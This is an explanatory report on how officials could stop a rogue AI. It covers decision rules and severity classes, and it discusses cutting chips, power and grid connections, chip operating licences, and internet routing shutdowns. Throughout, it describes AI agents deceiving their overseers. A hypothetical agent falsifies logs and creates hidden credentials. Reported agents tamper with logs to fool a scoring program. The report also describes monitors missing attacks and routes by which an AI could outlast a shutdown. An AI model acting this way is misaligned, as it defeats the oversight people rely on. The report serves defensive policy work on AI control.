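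A badly installed router in Arkansas caused the outage that grounded flights nationwide, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). The FAA's head gave Congress the most detailed explanation on 1 December, nearly three weeks after the outage. If officials had cut off data centres that night because they suspected a rogue AI, they would have created a second emergency. Accidental failures have looked suspicious before. An outage in 2023 also grounded flights nationwide and raised fears of a cyberattack, until the FAA found that contract workers had accidentally deleted files, according to Rose, Kim and Chappell's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026).

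The ground stop also shows why C should include the time people need to recover. Officials lifted the order after about four hours, but the disruption affected more than 1.5 million passengers and contributed to over 18,000 cancellations across three days. Recovering from an internet shutdown would probably be much harder.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, includes part of this weighing. It would have officials consider graduated measures, from slowing an AI down to shutting it off, that match the severity and immediacy of the risk. They would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. These provisions correspond roughly to p, L and C, but they leave out the chance that a measure will work. The bill allows emergency orders only after a finding that an incident has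 occurred. This helps to prevent disruptive false alarms, but it could delay a measure that causes little disruption and is worth using on weak evidence. The bill reduces this problem by defining an incident broadly enough to include an AI that conceals its actions from a monitoring system.

#### Not knowing whether a measure would work

The rule is fragile because responders may have no good estimate of e. Researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them, as Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). In the invented example, with a 50% chance that the threat is real, disconnecting the networks has an expected benefit of $100 billion if e is 60% and an expected loss of $50 billion if e is 30%. Experts could easily disagree by that much about an untried measure.

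Responders can partly avoid this uncertainty by calculating the lowest e that would justify a measure, C / (p × L). At the same 50% probability, disconnecting the networks must have at least a 40% chance of success, while closing the accounts needs only 1%. A 1% chance of success is much easier to defend than a 40% chance, so when nobody knows how well anything works, the rule favours measures with a low C.

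The rule is also unreliable when L is enormous. If the possible loss is a thousand times larger than in the example, disconnecting the networks seems worthwhile even with a 1 in 2,500 chance of success. If L stands for human extinction, the rule could justify almost any measure. But extreme measures can be very dangerous themselves. Vermeer warns that other nuclear powers could mistake an electromagnetic pulse for the start of a nuclear attack. C must then include the probability of a nuclear war multiplied by the loss it would cause, and a small chance of stopping the AI may no longer justify using the pulse.

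### Severity classes

Gruetzemacher's three classes of incident also differ in how much disruption they justify in response, from no more than the loss of one data centre (Class 0) to a widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure (Class 2). Each class has different measures for adversarial incidents, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control, and for accidental ones. An accident might involve many AI systems that interact too fast for people to oversee, or that compete for electricity or money until it runs out.

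| Class | Against an adversary | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, steps that need human approval |
| 1 | Network shutdowns, denial of compute, coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, emergency controls on compute |
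| 2 | Shutdown of power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separation of infrastructure across borders |

The measures against accidents are circuit breakers, automatic mechanisms that people install in advance and can reset quickly. For example, stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when safety readings go out of range. Circuit breakers work because an accident tends to stop once the systems involved can no longer affect each other. Gruetzemacher adds that a breaker must fail safely, disconnecting the systems if it is compromised.

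An adversary can adapt to a circuit breaker or wait for it to reset. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends deliberate escalation, in which progressively more senior officials authorise progressively harsher measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He takes the idea of an escalation ladder from nuclear strategy, where it served largely to signal resolve to an opponent. Its main purpose here is to keep the response proportionate and properly authorised. Preparing for escalation is politically difficult, while developers and regulators could install many circuit breakers now at relatively low cost.

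He considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would be catastrophic. The decision rule supports this view, since C would be enormous whenever an automatic system was triggered by mistake. He allows a possible exception for a breaker with an extreme threshold, in case an incident leaves people unable to carry out the measures themselves.

#### The grid of capability and entrenchment

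For adversarial incidents, Gruetzemacher combines the AI's strategic capability with its entrenchment, meaning how deeply it has embedded itself in important systems.

| | Low entrenchment | High entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| High capability | An AI that has just become independent and still relies on identifiable machines | A sophisticated AI that has prepared for countermeasures and may control money or physical assets |
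| Low capability | A nuisance that resists shutdown but is not hard to contain | A swarm of simple agents that copy themselves across cloud services and consumer devices |

Gruetzemacher reserves the term "rogue AI" for the combination of high capability and high entrenchment, although the other three cases can also meet Vermeer's definition. The grid shows why one scale of severity is not enough. The simple agents in a swarm may each be easy to stop, but finding them all requires measures with great reach. A local measure may be enough against an AI that has just escaped, but responders must act very quickly.

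One framework classifies accidents by their speed and entrenchment (how tightly the systems depend on each other) instead of by capability. A fast accident with little entrenchment resembles a sudden stock market crash. In a fast accident with high entrenchment, AI systems across several kinds of infrastructure may start reinforcing each other's behaviour. A slow accident with high entrenchment is a passive loss of control, which no emergency shutdown would fix.

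#### When to move up a class

Gruetzemacher suggests that responders should use a class of measures once an incident does about as much damage as those measures would cause. This prevents them from using a ruinous measure against a minor incident. But the threshold is too low if the threat is uncertain or the measure might fail. If the threat has a 50% chance of being real and the measure has a 40% chance of working, the measure has only a 20% chance of preventing the loss. The possible loss must then be at least five times the damage the measure would cause to justify using it.

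The threshold can also be too high if responders count only the damage so far. No countermeasure can undo that damage, and it matters mainly as evidence of what may follow. For Class 2, Gruetzemacher compares the harm a shutdown would cause with the threat the AI poses. The same comparison would make more sense for Class 1 than counting only past damage.

### Choosing a class before the facts are known

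The classes are easiest to use once responders know what kind of incident they face. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework and acknowledges that he does not explain how people would tell an accident from an adversary. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and a key need was to work out who or what was behind the attack.

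On the night of the ground stop, the classes would have given officials little guidance. They could see that a failure had disrupted national infrastructure, but not whether the cause was a faulty router, a malfunctioning AI tool or a hostile AI, each of which would have required a different response. Responders who mistake a hostile AI for a malfunction may reset the systems quickly and let it resume, while those who make the opposite mistake may keep hospitals or airports offline as they search for an attacker that doesn't exist.

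Some incidents fit both descriptions. About 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face without any human telling them to, which resembles the accidental coordination that Gruetzemacher describes. But AND Magazine reports that agents tried to tamper with logs and disguise their commands, as an adversary would. The investigators concluded that this deception targeted an automated scoring program, not people. Under either description, the appropriate first steps were to stop the agents and cancel the stolen passwords. In a mild incident, responders can take steps like these before they decide what kind of incident it is.

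Responders have less room to wait when a highly capable AI has just escaped. It may have done almost no damage, so a threshold based on damage would put it in Class 0 just when a stronger measure has the best chance of working. The grid is more useful here because it includes capability. Responders who know which model has escaped can look up its test results within minutes, although finding out how far it has spread may take days. If the tests show that it can break into defended systems and copy itself, they have good reason to shut down a whole cloud region in the first hours, while the AI still depends on machines they can identify.

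## Could its computing power be cut off?

Cutting off a rogue AI's computing power is the most direct way to stop it, because it can't run without chips. Switching off a machine can be as simple as unplugging it. It is harder to find the buildings that house the chips, get their owners to act, and make sure the machines don't keep running on their own power supply.

Colgan and colleagues order the ways of stopping an AI in the United States into six steps. Cutting off grid electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

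| Step | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The AI conceals its activity, or nobody watches carefully enough |
| 2. Revoke credentials and disconnect voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has passwords or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer does not control |
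| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network companies, internet exchanges, colocation operator | One connection stays open, or the legal powers don't fit |
| 6. Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses chips abroad |

A deployer is a company that puts a model to use, often one that another company developed. A colocation data centre is a building where many customers keep their servers. An internet exchange is a building where many networks connect to pass traffic to each other.

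### An agent on rented servers

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with their hypothetical agent that breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, while sending its owner falsified logs. The owner is a mid-sized firm that licenses a closed model from a leading developer, trains it further for commercial cyber operations, and runs it on rented capacity in a colocation data centre. The agent extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the defenders.

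The agent is a case of middle severity. It is moderately capable and out of control, but it runs on hardware that people can identify. Colgan and colleagues focus on this case because legal and organisational obstacles matter most there. Governments might quickly disregard those obstacles in a civilisational emergency.

#### Monitoring

Developers increasingly use one AI to watch another. Axios reports that OpenAI overhauled its response system after the attack on Hugging Face. An AI monitor now reads the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and alerts staff if an agent seems to be acting dangerously. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Pausing by default is sensible for a single agent because an unnecessary pause does little harm. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team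 more than a day before the break-in, but it is easier to design a monitor to catch a known attack than a new one.

Anthropic has published weaker results for its own monitor. It designed 40 simulated attacks and ran the monitor ten times on each. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time, 12 sometimes and 20 never. These failures were systematic, since a monitor that missed half of all attacks at random would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the same attack ten times. Running the same monitor more often would therefore not help much. Catching the attacks it always missed would take a better monitor or a different kind of evidence.

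In the example, monitoring fails because the firm relies on logs that the agent can alter. This worry is realistic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* collects evidence that AI systems can conceal their actions and fabricate data to deceive their operators. Records that the agent can't reach would be more trustworthy, such as the colocation operator's measurements of the traffic and electricity use of the firm's servers. But even good evidence may not lead to quick action. RAND found that AI companies had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

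#### Revoking credentials

An agent gets into other systems with credentials, such as passwords, access keys and digital tokens. When an administrator revokes a credential, the systems that accepted it refuse further requests that use it. The agent keeps running, but it can do less.

Companies already sell tools for stopping AI agents. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue. MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios cites no independent test of this.

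The hypothetical agent defeats this step by creating new credentials under the firm's verified billing relationship, so nobody has a complete list of them. Closing the firm's entire account would be more thorough than revoking credentials one by one. But the agent would keep any access it had gained to the other organisations' systems, and each of them would have to search for it separately.

#### Shutting down the model

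A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off every customer at once by stopping the programs that answer requests. In the example, however, the developer has licensed the model to the firm for private use. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the hardware it runs on, so ending the contract would not stop either.

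Some researchers have tried to tie models to particular hardware, so that a copy of the weights would run poorly elsewhere. This could make a licensed or stolen model easier to contain, because the developer would know which machines it needed. In mid-2025, Barnett and colleagues rated the idea's readiness as low, which in their scheme means that a measure has no working prototype or that nobody has yet defined important aspects of it.

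#### Shutting down the facility

The operator of a data centre can stop an AI without its passwords by cutting power to its servers. Each cabinet of servers has its own power circuits, which the operator can switch off without affecting other customers. Most servers have two power supplies on separate circuits, so the operator has to switch off both. Many data centres also have an emergency power-off button for firefighters, which disconnects the servers from the batteries and generators as well as the grid.

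The operator is much better placed than the utility to cut the power. The operator can cut off a single customer and disable the backup supply, while the utility can usually cut off only the whole building and leaves the backup supply working. The operator can also unplug the customer's network cables first, so that the agent can't copy itself elsewhere during the shutdown.

The weak point is that the operator may be unwilling to act. In the example, the operator sees a customer with a verified account that pays its bills, and switching off that customer's servers on a stranger's warning could breach its contract. Colgan and colleagues note that a court order could force the operator to comply but would take time. If the firm itself accepts the evidence, it can ask for its own servers to be switched off, so the agent gains most from keeping the firm deceived. Hall, in *What even is an AI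 kill switch?*, quotes Vermeer as saying that there are incentives not to use a kill switch even when it is trivial to build, because a shutdown has competitive and operational costs.

Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, thinks companies must decide in advance how they will respond, and that a kill switch has "no prayer" without the right policies. For instance, a colocation contract could let the operator disconnect a customer for an hour without liability if a named authority issued a warning. The operator would then have much less to lose if the warning turned out to be wrong.

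#### Forcing a network disconnection

If the operator won't act, authorities can try to cut the data centre's network connections from outside. A large data centre has fibre connections to several transit providers (companies that carry traffic to the rest of the internet) and often to other networks through an internet exchange. Each of those companies would have to disable its own connection.

The agent stays online if authorities miss even one connection, so their chance of success falls as the number of companies rises. If the building has ten connections and authorities have an independent 95% chance of closing each one in time, they have only about a 60% chance of closing all ten. Colocation data centres are especially difficult because they attract customers by offering many networks to choose from. Colgan and colleagues add that existing legal powers are ill-suited to this use, untested,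 or both.

Cutting off the building's internet access completely would contain the agent but would not stop it from computing. It would also take the building's other customers offline, unless the network companies could separate their traffic from the firm's. If authorities know which building the agent is in but can't get inside, disconnection is still more useful than a power cut alone because it works at once, whereas backup power could keep the computers running after a power cut.

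### What happens when the grid power goes off

A large data centre usually takes high-voltage electricity from the grid through its own substation, where transformers reduce the voltage. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, a system of batteries and electronics, before reaching the server cabinets.

Data centres often have equipment that disconnects them from the grid within milliseconds of detecting a disturbance and switches them to backup power, according to E&E News' *Texas takes aim at threat of ‘cascading’ outages*. If the incoming voltage drops, batteries supply the servers without a gap while diesel generators start, which normally takes less than a minute. The batteries usually last for several minutes, long enough for a second or third attempt if a generator doesn't start. Many sites store enough fuel to run the generators for a day or two and have contracts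 for more.

A utility that cuts off a data centre therefore creates the emergency that the data centre's engineers prepared for. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Large groups of data centres can also leave the grid without any order from a utility. According to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia in July 2024 caused data centres to switch to their own supplies almost simultaneously, removing about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid.

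How long an AI can keep running depends on which supplies responders can reach.

| What responders cut off | How long the servers typically keep running |
|---|---|
| Grid power | A day or two, or longer if fuel deliveries continue |
| Grid power and generators | Several minutes, on batteries |
| Grid power, generators and batteries | No time at all |

A rogue AI could use the hours on backup generators to copy itself elsewhere. Air and colleagues measured 30 to 60 minutes per copy, so two days on generators would allow 48 to 96 successive rounds of copying. The loss of grid power might also alert the AI that people were trying to stop it. Responders should therefore disconnect the network before they cut the power. They could also stop fuel deliveries, so that the generators would run out in a day or two instead of running indefinitely.

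Some data centres might shut down within minutes of a grid cut because their backup equipment fails. AI data centres' power demand rises and falls so quickly that batteries, generators and cooling systems are malfunctioning or wearing out far sooner than expected, according to The Star's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centres* (2026). Responders can't rely on such failures, because they won't know which sites have faulty equipment, and operators have strong commercial reasons to repair it.

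#### Data centres with their own power stations

A growing number of data centres may not need the grid even in normal operation. *Multiscale Grid Intelligence to Fight AI Data Centre Grid Defection* (Morstyn, Zhou and Whitfield) reports that connecting to the grid can now take more than five years in the United States and Europe, while companies plan sites that would draw up to 5 gigawatts. It describes a trend towards "grid defection", in which developers build their own power generation instead of waiting for a connection.

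TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines. It also cites an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that up to 58% of data centres' power demand would have to come from alternative sources for them to keep expanding at the current rate without drawing more power from the grid. Howden's figure is a projection, not a count of existing sites, but the trend would make cutting grid power a less reliable way to shut data centres down.

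Gas turbines normally get their fuel by pipeline, so a site that stores no alternative fuel would lose its turbines soon after someone closed the valve. Authorities would need a pipeline company to cooperate, as well as a utility, and the same pipeline might serve homes or other power stations.

#### The damage a power cut would do

Cutting the power to a whole data centre is a very imprecise way to stop one copy of an AI, because it would interrupt everything else running there. E&E News reports that most data centres seeking a grid connection in Texas plan to use more than 750 megawatts each, and some could use more than 4,000. An H100 chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A copy of a very large model running on 16 of these chips would therefore use about 22 kilowatts, while a 750-megawatt site uses more than 33,000 times as much.

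Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned Texas legislators of "significant consequences" from even a "momentary interruption", according to The Spokesman-Review. He listed governments, police, hospitals and banks among the data centers' customers. Diorio was arguing against a law that would inconvenience his members, and backup power is meant to prevent such interruptions. His warning applies more strongly to a successful shutdown, because batteries and generators would no longer protect those customers.

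Disconnecting several huge sites at the same instant can also destabilize the grid, because power stations suddenly produce more electricity than people are using. Frequency and voltage rise, and other equipment may disconnect to prevent damage, which can start a chain of further failures. Grid operators could avoid this by reducing demand in stages, but that would give a rogue AI more warning.

Authorities first have to know which building to cut off. Colgan and colleagues count the AI's physical location among the main reasons a shutdown order could fail. The sites that could host a rogue agent are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train one. A utility knows how much electricity each customer uses but not what software they run.

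Colgan and colleagues conclude that cutting grid power is "at best a weak backstop". They think neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough, and that if private firms don't act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts. Their analysis covers only agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. If an agent moves faster than people can detect it and issue an order, they think cutting the power is unlikely to work.

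### The Texas precedent

Texas's Senate Bill 6, adopted in 2025, lets utilities forcibly disconnect large, non-critical electricity users during grid emergencies. pv magazine calls it a "kill switch" law and lists very large data centres among the users it affects. The law is meant to keep the power on for as many people as possible when supplies run short.

The law is a useful precedent in some respects. It shows that a government can make large data centres accept sudden disconnection as a condition of using the grid. It also requires them to tell ERCOT, the operator of most of the Texas grid, about their backup generators and other energy sources, according to The Austin Chronicle. Responders to a rogue AI would need this information to know what else to switch off.

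However, a disconnection could achieve everything the Texas law intends and still leave a rogue AI running. The law is meant to free electricity for other users, and a site does that just as well by switching to its own generators as by shutting down. Backup power is the main obstacle to stopping an AI this way, so a law meant to do that would have to cover the generators and batteries too.

The threshold is also too high. The law applies to users of 75 megawatts or more, enough for about 50,000 H100 chips. The agent on rented servers could run in a building that uses far less power, and so could hundreds of copies of a very large model. The bill did not define what counts as an emergency either. ERCOT told the Austin Chronicle that it would work out the emergency thresholds with the state's Public Utility Commission and others, but those thresholds would define when electricity is scarce,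 and an AI can be dangerous when electricity is plentiful.

The law may also encourage data centres to depend less on the grid. James Roth of Bloom Energy told ESS News that the risk of sudden shutoffs is "simply unsustainable" for operators who have promised their customers continuous service. Bloom sells on-site power systems, so Roth has an interest in saying so, but the incentive he describes is real. A stricter law that covered only the grid connection could make future data centres harder to switch off from outside.

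### Controls built into the chips

A control inside the chip would avoid many of these difficulties because it would work in any building, with any source of power, and without the operator's help. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes an earlier paper by researchers from universities and companies, including OpenAI. The paper argued that hardware is an attractive place to intervene because AI computing power is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" and comes from a highly concentrated supply chain. People can find large collections of chips, deny them to particular users and count them, and a few manufacturers could add a control to nearly all new chips.

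#### Operating licences

In 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed chips that run only with valid authorisation. It called the authorisation an operating licence. A scheme of this kind could work as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a small secure component in each chip, which can check digital signatures.
2. The licensing authority sends the chip a signed message that allows it to run for a set period.
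3. Before the period ends, the chip asks for a new message.
4. If no valid message arrives, the chip stops or slows down.

With an ordinary kill switch, the chip runs until it receives an order to stop, so a rogue AI that controlled the machine's network connection could block the order. Blocking a licence renewal would not help the AI, because the chip would stop when the licence ran out. Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposed to Hall a very strict version of the licence scheme, in which each chip must receive a keep-alive message every minute.

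A shorter licence stops chips sooner but makes them more vulnerable to failures of the licensing system. With a one-minute licence, a chip would stop within a minute of the authority's decision, but if the licensing system failed for more than a minute, every chip that depended on it would stop. A short failure would do little harm with a 30-day licence, but a rogue AI might keep running for a month. Even a one-day licence would leave time for up to 48 rounds of copying at the speed that Air and colleagues measured. If chips renewed their one-day licences at evenly spread times and only at the last moment, a six-hour failure would stop a quarter of them. Chips could renew early to avoid this, but they would then run for longer, on average, after a shutdown order.

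A licence also applies to a chip regardless of whether it is running a rogue agent or reading hospital scans. If responders know which chips the AI is using, they can refuse to renew just those licences, which would be far more precise than cutting off a building. If they don't know, they have to choose between leaving the AI running and stopping every chip in a region or the world. Requiring licences for all chips would make a global shutdown technically possible, but the collateral harm would still be enormous.

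#### Location checks

A chip can also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres of cable away. Someone could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but couldn't make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel.

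The method can therefore confirm that a chip is near where it is supposed to be. It is less useful for finding a missing chip, because a chip that has been moved may not respond. If each chip also needed a licence, the authority could refuse to renew it for any chip whose location it could not confirm. A rogue AI would then have trouble using smuggled chips, although it could still hide on registered ones.

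#### What exists at the end of 2026

Only some of the system's components exist. Axios reported in September 2026 that versions of the technology behind operating licences were already available, and that CNAS thinks they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. This hardening is essential because a rogue AI that can break into defended computers would be capable of such attempts.

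Barnett and colleagues made a similar distinction in their readiness grades of mid-2025. They gave a high grade to restrictions at the data-centre level, including kill switches for chips and limits on the connections between chips, which face no technological hurdles. They gave a low grade to restrictions that rely on secure features inside the chip, and to checks that new chips contain those features. So a cooperative operator could install an effective switch now, but a switch that works against the operator's wishes needs more research.

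Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has since built software that could indicate which country a chip is operating in, Reuters reported in December 2025. Customers choose whether to install it, so it is useful to an honest company that wants to keep track of its hardware, but not against an operator that wants to hide where its chips are.

Barnett and colleagues discuss chips that can run finished models but can't train new ones efficiently. Such chips could slow the development of dangerous systems, but they would do little against a rogue AI that has already escaped, because it needs only to run, which these chips allow.

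#### How many chips would lack a control

Operating licences are still only a proposal, and Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch. Almost all AI chips in use at the end of 2026 therefore lack a control that an outside authority could use to stop them.

Requiring licences on new chips would quite quickly reduce older chips' share of the world's AI hardware, because the total stock is growing fast. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If growth continued at that rate and every new chip had a licence from a certain date, the older chips' share would shrink as follows.

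| Years after the requirement begins | Share of AI computing power without a licence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 1% |

The table assumes that nobody scraps old chips and that every manufacturer complies. The second assumption is optimistic. CNAS itself points out that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in all of the most advanced ones. The shares measure computing power. Older chips are slower, so they would make up a larger share of chips by number.

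Licences on new chips could eventually deny a rogue AI most of the world's computing power, which would limit what it could do, but it would still have plenty of places to survive. The 10% of computing power not covered after two years would consist of every AI chip that existed when the requirement began, and a rogue AI needs only 16 of those chips to run a copy of a very large open-weight model. Gaming computers would add more places unless the requirement covered them too.

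#### Is a switch itself a weakness?

Nvidia opposes building kill switches into chips at all. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued in August 2025 that they would be a gift to hackers and hostile states, who could exploit a switch meant for legitimate use. Hospitals, banks and power companies increasingly depend on these chips, so anyone who stole the means to disable the chips could cause a disaster without any rogue AI. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may avoid chips that American authorities could turn off.

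The objection is even stronger when the attacker is the rogue AI. Defenders would probably use their own AI models, as Hugging Face did during the attack in July. An AI that obtained the licensing authority's signing key could issue valid licences to its own chips and withhold them from everyone else's, so the switch would weaken the defenders more than the AI.

One reply is that people already accept such switches in their phones. Owners can lock or erase a stolen phone remotely, and most are glad to have the option. Reber answers that the phone's owner controls that feature and can decline it, while someone else would control a compulsory switch in a chip. He is right about this difference, but an owner who can decline the switch can also decline to use it on a rogue AI, so an optional switch would be missing in the cases where the operator is the problem.

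The risk of an attacker misusing a chip shutdown system depends on its design. Chips accept software updates signed by the manufacturer, so a thief who stole the signing key could already do great damage. A licensing system could divide the power to stop chips among several organisations, so that no single stolen key would be enough. It could also limit how many chips anyone can stop in an hour without further approval. These precautions would make an attack harder, but they would also slow a legitimate shutdown, and no one has shown that they would withstand a highly capable AI.

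The objection is most convincing against a single switch for all the world's chips. It is much weaker against a switch that each data centre operates for its own machines, because a thief who stole one would control only that data centre. A reasonable policy would require local switches now and continue research on licences, but would not make every chip depend on licences until independent teams have tried and failed to break the licensing system.

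### When the AI is not in a data centre

All of these measures become much weaker if the AI has moved to ordinary computers. Barnett and colleagues, who list measures for an emergency shutdown, consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI contained in data centres. They think it is unclear whether shutting down one that has spread widely across personal computers is technically feasible.

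The first step is tracing, which means finding the physical machines on which the AI is running. Investigators might follow its internet addresses. They might also use watermarks (hidden patterns in the text a model produces) and other tools that recognise AI-written text, which could reveal accounts the AI was using to communicate. But an address may lead only to a machine that passes messages on, and many legitimate accounts now post text from the same models. Barnett and colleagues warn that tracing could be "very difficult or effectively impossible".

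Responders could also try to stop the AI from obtaining more hardware. Cloud companies, online financial services and freelance work platforms could demand stronger proof of identity, or proof that the customer is human. Security teams could look for vulnerable servers and fix them before the AI finds them, and governments could ask the public not to cooperate with it. These measures cause far less collateral harm than a power cut, and some are worth having anyway because they also hinder criminals. However, they would not stop copies already running, and an AI could pass the identity checks by paying a person to rent servers.

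Barnett and colleagues suggest research into last resorts against an AI that has spread beyond reach, including shutting down parts of the electrical grid. A blackout would stop desktop computers within seconds, but laptops would keep running on batteries and data centres on generators. People would lose heating, refrigeration and water pumps while the best-equipped copies of the AI kept running. A regional blackout is therefore a poor way to cut off a rogue AI's computing power unless responders have already dealt with the data centres by other means.

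### Which rogue AIs this could stop

Cutting off computing power is enough in the mildest case, an agent that misbehaves on servers its owner controls. The owner has the authority to switch them off and doesn't need a utility, a court or a special chip. Vermeer thinks local interventions could have been enough for the incidents seen so far. But the owner may not notice in time, given how many simulated attacks Anthropic's monitor missed, and may not accept the cost of stopping a profitable system.

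In the middle case, these measures can work if responders know which building the agent is running in and act before it has copied itself elsewhere. Ideally, the data centre operator would unplug the network first and then switch off the servers running the agent, including their backup power. Measures taken from outside the building are all slower or less precise. Governments that want to be able to stop such an agent would therefore gain more from prior agreements with data centre operators than from a new switch at the electricity company.

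The same measures could only hinder an AI that has already spread across many countries. Vermeer told Hall that doing any of this on a global scale would be "almost impossible". Hindering the AI can still be worthwhile, though. In the example for Crawley and Tanaka's growth equation, a rogue population that lost 10% of its members in each period grew if more than 20% of its attempts to add new ones succeeded. If data centre operators raised the losses to 30%, more than 60% of the attempts would have to succeed for the population to grow. If losses exceeded 50%, it would shrink even if every attempt succeeded. Operators would have to keep removing copies at that rate until none remained, and the copies on private computers would be the last to be removed.

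## Could the internet be shut down to contain it?

Copies of a rogue AI on private computers, or in data centres whose owners refuse to act, may keep running whatever the authorities do about power and chips. Responders could still try to cut the connections between them, so that the AI can't send its weights to new machines or coordinate existing copies. Cutting off a single building is fairly simple once responders know which one to target. Vermeer considers whether the United States could cut off the whole internet, and concludes that interfering with traffic routes or the directory of internet names might shut it down for a while, but that nobody could physically disconnect all of it fast enough to matter.

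### How traffic finds its way

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, called autonomous systems, each belonging to a single organisation such as a phone company, a university or a cloud provider. Data travelling from a university in Brazil to a hospital in Japan normally passes through several of them. An October 2026 report on *routing-wg*, a RIPE mailing list for network operators, gives an average path of 4.7 networks, as seen from a router in Japan.

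Networks use BGP to work out these paths. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and they pass the announcement on. According to *BGP in 2025* (2026), a yearly review by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, when a network withdraws an announcement, a router that was using the route searches its other stored announcements for another way to the same addresses. If it finds one, it switches to that route and informs its neighbours. It passes on the withdrawal only if it finds none. Because routers do this automatically, a shutdown has to remove every path to a destination, not just the best one.

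People mostly use names instead of numerical addresses, so a computer usually has to look up a name before it can connect. It sends the name to a nearby server called a resolver. If the resolver doesn't have the answer stored, it queries one of the root servers at the top of DNS to find out which machines handle the name's ending, such as .org, and then queries those machines for the address. The resolver stores each answer for hours or days, so most lookups never reach a root server.

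Networks connect physically at internet exchange points or through private cables between two companies. Undersea cables carry more than 99% of traffic between continents, according to an industry estimate that Vermeer cites with some caution. Satellites carry most of the rest.

### Withdrawing the routes

A small group of companies, known as Tier 1 networks, runs the backbone of the internet. They own infrastructure in several countries and exchange traffic with each other without charge, and together they can reach every other network. Vermeer thinks that if they all withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Smaller networks would lose the long-distance paths between them, although a phone company could still carry traffic between its own customers.

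The plan needs almost all the Tier 1 companies to take part. Vermeer notes that nobody publishes a full list of them and that most are probably outside the United States. If only the American companies withdrew their routes, they might cut the United States off from the rest of the world and leave the AI free everywhere else. Even if every company agreed, the plan would work only if they could stop their routing quickly and the AI couldn't set up fast routes through smaller networks. Vermeer doubts that a highly capable AI would find it difficult to set up such routes, since it could use systems it already controlled.

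The AI would have plenty of smaller networks to try. Of the 79,532 networks visible from an APNIC router in Japan in October 2026, 11,176 carried traffic for others, according to the report on RIPE's mailing list. Vermeer puts the total number of networks at about 200,000, which is far too high. APNIC counted 77,900 in January 2026, and The ISP Column (2025) counted 83,739 on an ordinary day in May 2025. Inactive networks can't explain the gap, because registries have issued about 52,000 identification numbers in the newer, longer format and the older format has room for fewer than 65,000, which limits the total to about 117,000. The plan still wouldn't work with the lower count, because no government could command 80,000 organisations.

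On 30 August 2020, a faulty filtering rule brought down much of the backbone of CenturyLink, an American Tier 1 company, for about five hours. Its routers also kept announcing routes that other networks had withdrawn, so traffic kept flowing into a network that couldn't deliver it. Many websites and online games stopped working. Yet the network company Cloudflare estimated that worldwide traffic fell by only about 3.5%, because most of it could use other backbones. The loss would be far greater if every backbone failed together, since none would be left to take over. But a government that gained control of most of the Tier 1 companies and missed a few might cut traffic by much less than it hoped.

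A withdrawal would take effect within minutes and could last as long as the companies kept it in place. Vermeer expects monitoring systems to detect such a large anomaly and perhaps to reverse or filter it automatically. Restoring the routes might be messier than removing them. APNIC explains that a router may discard some changes if it receives them faster than it can process them. BGP does not regularly resend old information, so the router can go on announcing "ghost" routes to places it can no longer reach.

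#### Certificates as a central switch

A newer security system could make routing easier to control from a few places. Many networks now hold digital certificates that confirm which blocks of addresses they may announce, and five regional registries are at the top of the system. In *Internet Kill Switches Demystified*, Rothenberger, Asoni and colleagues (2017) found that a hostile government that gained control of such certificates could disconnect another country, and that recovery might take up to 48 hours.

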